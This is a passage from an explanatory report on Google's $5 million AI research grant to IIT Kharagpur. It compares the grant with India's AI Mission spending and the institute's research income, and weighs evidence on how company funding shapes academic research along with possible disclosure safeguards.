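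The school plans laboratories hosted by companies, and wants to test medical AI at the institute's hospital. Healthcare is not among Google's four fields, so the two programmes need not overlap much. The institute also has a privately backed centre for AI in mining, which it modelled on a Bosch-funded centre at IIT Madras, according to Careers360's *IIT Kharagpur launches Vikram Sodhi Centre of Excellence*.

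### What has the government actually spent?

The IndiaAI Mission has an approved budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years (Sahdev, 2026, *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*). The yearly figures below are much lower. Most come from *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), a brief by the research body PRS Legislative Research, and the first revised estimate is from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*.

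| Financial year | Original budget (Rs crore) | Revised estimate (Rs crore) | Spent (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | – |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

Google's Rs 46.3 crore is 2.4 times what the mission spent in 2024–25 and just under 5 per cent of its budget for this year. The government's revised estimate for 2024–25, made before the year ended, was nine times what the mission actually spent, so the revised estimate of Rs 800 crore for the following year may also be too high. Even if the mission spends that amount and this year's full budget, it will have used only 18 per cent of its approved money in three years.

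Computing accounts for more than 40 per cent of the mission's total budget. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (February 2026) reports that the mission had disbursed more than Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies, over 85 per cent of it for Indian generative AI models. That can't be the amount paid in cash, since the mission's entire spending up to March 2026 was about Rs 819 crore, according to the budget figures. The Rs 1,100 crore is more likely the value of the subsidies the government had approved.

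Sahdev thinks the emphasis on computing is a mistake, because chips get cheaper without public help, while collecting Indian-language data takes deliberate effort. The point about data is good, and Google's money could pay for some of that collection. But Kharagpur would also benefit from the subsidy, which makes the computing in the illustrative budget affordable.

By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is an average of about 39,000 hours per project. The illustrative budget, at 200,000 hours a year, would need about five average allocations annually.

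ANI also reports that the mission has approved 58 AI Centres of Excellence in the states and union territories. These are separate from the four that Google supports, which come under the education ministry. In October 2024 the ministry put the cost of the first three at Rs 990 crore over five years, and in the 2025 budget the government promised Rs 500 crore for the fourth, which focuses on education. The government's funding for the four averages Rs 373 crore per centre. Google's averages $2 million, or about Rs 18.5 crore, which adds 5 per cent to the government's funding.

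Kharagpur's researchers can also apply for general science funding. The national research foundation is meant to be the largest source of grants, with Rs 50,000 crore over five years. Takshashila Institution reports that only Rs 14,000 crore of this comes from the central government, and that the rest should come from companies, philanthropists and others. Google's award is the kind of private money the government hopes to attract, but it would take nearly 800 awards of that size to raise the other Rs 36,000 crore.

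A second public fund is twice as large, at Rs 1 lakh crore (one trillion rupees) over six years, but it lends to and invests in companies, so professors can't rely on it to pay doctoral students. PRS Legislative Research's *Analysis of Expenditure 2026-27* finds that the education ministry's funds for research and innovation in higher education remained underused from 2017–18 to 2024–25.

### The award and IIT Kharagpur's finances

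IIT Kharagpur depends mainly on the central government for funding. The audit report in its *Annual Accounts 2024-25* puts government grants for the year at Rs 940.68 crore, most of which went on running costs such as salaries and pensions.

It is better to compare Google's money with IIT Kharagpur's research income. NIRF's *Data Submitted by Institution for India Rankings '2025'*, the institute's filing for the government's university rankings, lists the research income it received in 2023–24. The filing is for the engineering ranking, so income for the whole institute may be somewhat higher. *IIT Kharagpur saw 15 admissions to sports, Science Olympiad seats* (Shukla, 2026) gives the director's figure for new research projects in a more recent year.

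| Compared with | Amount (Rs crore) | Whole award as a share | One-fifth of the award as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grants, 2024–25 | 941 | 5% | 1% |
| Sponsored research income, 2023–24 | 160 | 29% | 6% |
| Sponsored research and consultancy income, 2023–24 | 204 | 23% | 5% |
| Sponsored projects won, 2025–26 | 359 | 13% | – |

The 29 per cent figure compares the whole award with one year's sponsored research income, which is fair only if Google pays everything at once. If Google pays over five years, the award would add about 6 per cent to that income each year. This would be useful but within the normal variation, since the income fell by 17 per cent between 2022–23 and 2023–24.

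Google's award can be compared directly with the projects the institute has won, because both figures are the full value of the awards. The institute won 336 sponsored projects in 2025–26, worth Rs 1.07 crore each on average, and Google's award is 43 times that average. Few professors there are likely to have ever had a grant this large, though Google's money will probably be spread over many of them.

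IIT Bombay received Rs 700 crore for research and consultancy projects in 2023–24, according to Free Press Journal's *IIT-Bombay Sees 22 Pc Growth In R&D Funds*. That is more than three times the amount in Kharagpur's filing, and Google's $5 million would have been less than 7 per cent of IIT Bombay's total.

### Data centres are a different kind of money

Google has also announced $15 billion of investment in India over five years, including an AI hub in the south-eastern port city of Visakhapatnam, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). That averages $8.2 million a day, so the institute's $5 million equals less than 15 hours of the planned investment. Outlook Business reports larger plans by Microsoft ($17.5 billion from 2026 to 2029) and Amazon ($35 billion by 2030), though these also cover things such as training and exports.

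Google's data centre spending is 3,000 times larger than its research grant, but that ratio does not show how much it cares about each, because the two sums are not alternatives. Google will own the machines in a data centre, sell computing time on them or use them for its own products, and expect to earn back more than it spent. It will not get the grant money back, and any return on it is indirect.

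The government also treats the data centres as a business in its tax policy. Menon reports that the 2026–27 budget gives foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services they run from Indian data centres, if they serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

The money also goes to different people. Much of the cost of an AI data centre is chips, which India mostly has to import, whereas Kharagpur could spend most of a research grant on salaries in India. The Rs 46 crore could support 190 doctoral fellows for five years or buy perhaps a dozen powerful AI servers for a data centre. The Visakhapatnam hub may not help Kharagpur's researchers either, because they would have to pay for time on its machines like any other customer unless Google gave them credits.

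### Pledges and payments

Most of the sums in the first table are promises, and funders tend to pay promised research money slowly. IIT Kanpur's *DoRA Annual Report 2024-25* records Rs 159.70 crore in donations received that year against Rs 265.24 crore pledged, or 60 per cent. Many large gifts come in instalments, so the gap doesn't mean that donors broke their promises. Free Press Journal reports that funders of projects at IIT Bombay also usually release the money in phases over two to five years.

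Auditors found that some funders still owed Kharagpur a total of Rs 11.34 crore for research and consultancy projects that had already closed. The institute replied that it had reduced the total from Rs 14.73 crore and was working on the rest.

Even after an institute receives money, it can take a long time to reach researchers. In 2024–25 the housing ministry paid Kharagpur Rs 250 crore for an urban-planning centre, more than five times Google's award. By the end of the financial year, the institute had spent Rs 42 lakh of it and earned Rs 9.95 crore in interest. This isn't necessarily mismanagement, since a new centre needs staff and premises before it can spend much. Google's programme should start faster because some of the research groups already exist. But because the financial year ends on 31 March, the institute's accounts for 2026–27 could easily show only a small part of the $5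 million as received, and less as spent.

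## What does Google gain, and does company money shape university research?

Google said the funding reflects its commitment to working with universities on AI that benefits society, according to IANS. Even if that commitment is sincere, the company may also expect something in return. A grant to a leading engineering university could bring it graduates to hire, data in Indian languages, new users and goodwill from the Indian government. Some of these benefits are documented, and the rest are reasonable guesses.

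### Graduates and language data

Much of the AI talent Pichai hopes the programme will develop will probably end up in companies. In North America, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Google already pays fellowships to some doctoral students in Kharagpur's AI department, and it could recruit there without giving the institute anything more. For recruiting, the main extra benefit of the $5 million would be that Google's researchers get to know students' work before other employers do. This is an inference, because Google's stated reasons don't mention hiring.

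The benefit from language data is much better documented. Google staff work with the institute's researchers on the Amplify Initiative, and NE Herald names one from the Bangalore office who joined the team at its exhibition stall. Google has already used the African Amplify data to train a safety filter, and Indian data could be just as useful. Even if competitors can use the data for free, Google would probably have a head start because it helped plan the collection. It also gets testers who know languages such as Odia and can report mistakes for its engineers to fix.

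### Free Gemini plans for students

Google's commercial interest in Indian students is easiest to see in its free study tools. In July 2025, it offered students in India aged 18 and over a free year of Google AI Pro, a subscription that includes its Gemini chatbot (Google, *Students in India Just Got a Gemini Upgrade*, 2025). The plan normally cost Rs 19,500 a year (Outlook Business, *Google Offers Free One‑Year Google AI Pro Access to Indian College Students*).

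Students needed a valid payment method on their Google account. Republic World's *Google Gemini AI Pro Plan Now Free for Students in India* adds that anyone with an active account on Google One, the company's storage subscription, was ineligible. That suggests Google mainly wanted new customers.

Google now offers students a free year of a cheaper plan, AI Plus. It says students whose 2025 trial has expired can also take the offer. Students must again provide a payment method, according to the small print in Google's *Start the academic year with one year of Gemini, on us*. Unless they cancel, Google charges them $4.99 a month, or the local equivalent, after the free year. At that price, Google would receive $5 million a year, before costs, if about 83,500 students kept the plan.

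None of the coverage connects these plans with the money for Kharagpur. But the institute will teach students and teachers to use AI, and it has to use somebody's tools. If the courses teach only Gemini, part of a university grant will pay for product training. Having learners compare Gemini with two or three rivals would cost little more and give them better practice at spotting wrong answers.

### Standing with the government

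Pichai tied the funding to Modi's vision for AI, and Google has several other projects that serve the government's plans. Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* lists a climate technology centre, run with the office of the government's principal scientific adviser, and AI training for civil servants. Google.org is also giving Wadhwani AI Rs 85 crore, nearly twice the Kharagpur award, to bring AI to government-owned education platforms, according to Google's *Building the Future of Learning*.

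The projects are documented, but any goodwill they earn Google is inferred. Google has reason to want goodwill in India. In October 2022 the Competition Commission of India fined the company Rs 1,337.76 crore over its Android phone software, 29 times what it is now giving Kharagpur. There is no evidence that grants to universities make Indian regulators more lenient.

### How common are company ties?

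Large technology companies have long funded university computer science. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They found that 77 had received a grant or award from at least one of 14 technology companies and 72 apparently had not. The other 118 hadn't published enough information to tell.

The paper's figure of 52 per cent leaves out those 118 professors. The true share would be 29 per cent if none of them had company money and 73 per cent if all of them did. If past jobs and funding during their studies also count, 84 per cent of the professors with known histories had some tie to a company. Even an internship twenty years ago counts, so the figure is a poor measure of influence. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies with the tobacco industry, whose motives for funding research came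 out in court, but say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics.

Companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010, according to 2023 work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson that Brookings summarises. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a similar count for 2024, which put industry's share of "notable" models at 90 per cent. Companies' greater computing power, data and money for salaries explain most of industry's lead. But these counts don't measure whether a grant changes what a professor studies. The MIT project behind the Brookings article takes money from Microsoft and IBM, and it still published a warning about industry.

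Newer studies look at individual papers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked author affiliations in 58,687 papers on language processing. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at the funders thanked in each paper. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, searched for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, joint work or employment.

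| Study | Sample | Type of company tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Professors at four universities with known funding | Grant or award | 52% |
| Brookings | Papers at ten leading AI conferences, 2020 | Co-author | 38% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language-processing papers, 2000–2024 | Author affiliation | 28% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten leading AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Acknowledged funding | 10% |
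| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 social media papers in leading journals | Recent funding, joint work or employment | 49% |

The shares differ largely because the studies count different things. Kharagpur's tie to Google will be a grant, so the closest comparison is with company funding, which only 10 per cent of the conference papers acknowledged, compared with 51 per cent for public or non-profit funding. The true company share is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and may not mention free computing time.

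Company-funded papers are also cited more. Gnewuch and Ruas report a median of 86 citations for them, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding. This may be because companies choose researchers who are already successful. Gnewuch and Ruas also overstate the link between funding and citations. They treat a correlation of 0.133 as explaining 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2 per cent.

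The social media study has the most suggestive evidence about company influence on research topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company money changed researchers' interests or went to researchers whose interests already suited the companies.

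### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how funding relates to results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trials name their funders and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked. At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality.

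By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were at least as careful as the others. They did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment. The difference in results must have other causes, such as testing a drug against a weak alternative or leaving bad results unpublished. Some of it may not be bias, since a company can choose to pay only for trials it expects to succeed.

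Shared funding may slightly reduce a company's influence on results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of heavily cited trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. The two groups may have differed in other ways, however, and 80 per cent is still high.

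Most of Kharagpur's projects will not resemble a drug trial, in which a company pays to test its own product. Google sells nothing that depends on whether a new crystal is stable. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* also notes that less is known about company money in basic science than in clinical trials.

The medical evidence is most relevant to educational technology and language testing, where Google could end up funding evaluations of its own products. For example, the institute might use the money to test a Gemini tutor in schools, or to rank Gemini against other models in Bengali.

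### Would the money change research at Kharagpur?

Google has already influenced the choice of topics by naming four fields. Kharagpur's researchers were working in all of them before the announcement, so the money is more likely to expand existing research than to redirect it. Expanding existing research can still skew a field. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and doesn't interfere in their work. Those researchers can then publish more and advance faster than their colleagues, even if the funding changes nobody's views.

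The award is large for the institute's AI researchers, since the 40 doctoral fellows in the illustrative budget would be about as many as the AI department has now. A student who wanted to study how Google's search rankings affect Indian news sites would probably have to find another funder. Letting academics propose the projects, which is the usual answer to this concern, is a good safeguard only if they can propose something Google might dislike and still get the money. That depends on the selection process, which neither Google nor the institute has made public.

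The conflict of interest is more obvious at IIT Madras, where Google was the first "platinum consortium" member of the Centre for Responsible AI, according to IIT Madras' *Platinum Consortium*. A centre that studies whether companies use AI responsibly has more occasion to criticise Google than a group that studies rice yields.

Dependence on Google's tools doesn't look like a serious problem yet. Kharagpur's experiments with Santali and with crystals both used Meta's Llama. But the money for AI frameworks and tools could change that, especially if some of it comes as cloud credits. A research group that builds its software around one company's cloud may have to rewrite much of it when the credits run out. Social media researchers had a similar problem in 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its data. The institute could reduce the risk by requiring every project's code to also run on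 the government's subsidised chips.

Contracts are more likely than gifts to restrict publishing. Companies often ask to see papers before publication so that they can apply for patents, and a long enough delay can suppress an unfavorable result. If the institute signs a contract, it should limit the company's review to a short period, such as 60 days, and keep the final say over the text.

Papers co-written with Google employees are a separate problem. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Google did not address this instruction to professors with its grants, but Amplify is a joint project, so any paper with a Google co-author could have to pass the company's internal review.

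Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects to detect, because there is no record of the papers researchers chose not to write. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of Toronto's Vector Institute, which got about a third of its money from industry and said little about the ethical issues its funders had caused. They concede that the funding may not be the reason.

The pressure on researchers at Kharagpur could be social as well as financial. The head of Google is the institute's best-known graduate, and a young lecturer might hesitate to embarrass the company even if the grant had no conditions. The financial pressure would be weaker if Google paid the full amount at the start, because it could not then withhold later instalments.

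### Disclosure and other safeguards

Google has argued that it matters who pays for research. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, when the non-profit Campaign for Accountability published work critical of Google, the company questioned it because the group had received money from Oracle, a rival. By the same reasoning, every paper from the Kharagpur programme should name Google as its funder.

Researchers often fail to disclose such ties when disclosure is left to them. In the social media study, 42 per cent of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests had company ties recent enough for the journals' rules to cover. Many of the ties were past collaborations, which some authors may not have thought of as conflicts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a case that is harder to excuse, an article on AI policy by seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed affiliations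 with companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

Language-processing conferences didn't require a conflict-of-interest statement, so Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short declaration or a tick box when authors submit a paper. Kharagpur could adopt the same rule for this programme without waiting for the conferences. University conflict-of-interest rules tend to focus on a professor's personal interests, such as shares and consulting fees, so a grant to the whole institute could easily fall outside them.

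Unrestricted gifts give a company the least formal control over research but are the hardest to trace. Bak-Coleman and colleagues were able to compare some journal editors' CVs with public records, and found that only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded the editors appeared in those records. The institute could keep the advantages of a gift without the secrecy by publishing the gift letter.

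Disclosing who funded a study lets readers treat its results with caution, but it doesn't make them more reliable. Drug companies are named on most of the trials they pay for, and the gap in results persists. Publishing data and code helps more, because other researchers can then repeat the work. For a school trial or a ranking that includes Gemini, the institute should also have people without Google funding do the analysis.

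The strictest safeguard is to refuse the money, but Kharagpur would lose a lot by doing so. When Google funded the four AI Centres of Excellence, India's education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, said that a competitive AI ecosystem needs long-term partnerships with industry as well as public investment (Free Press Journal, *Google Announces $8 Million Funding For Four AI Centres Of Excellence*). He was thanking a donor at the time, but his argument is reasonable, particularly when the government has been slow to spend its own AI budget.

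It is a weaker argument for letting Google pay for tests of its own products, because these tests are cheap enough to fund from elsewhere. At the illustrative budget's rates, checking 10,000 of Gemini's answers in Bengali, at twenty an hour, would take 500 hours and cost Rs 1.5 lakh, which the institute could easily cover from its own research funds.
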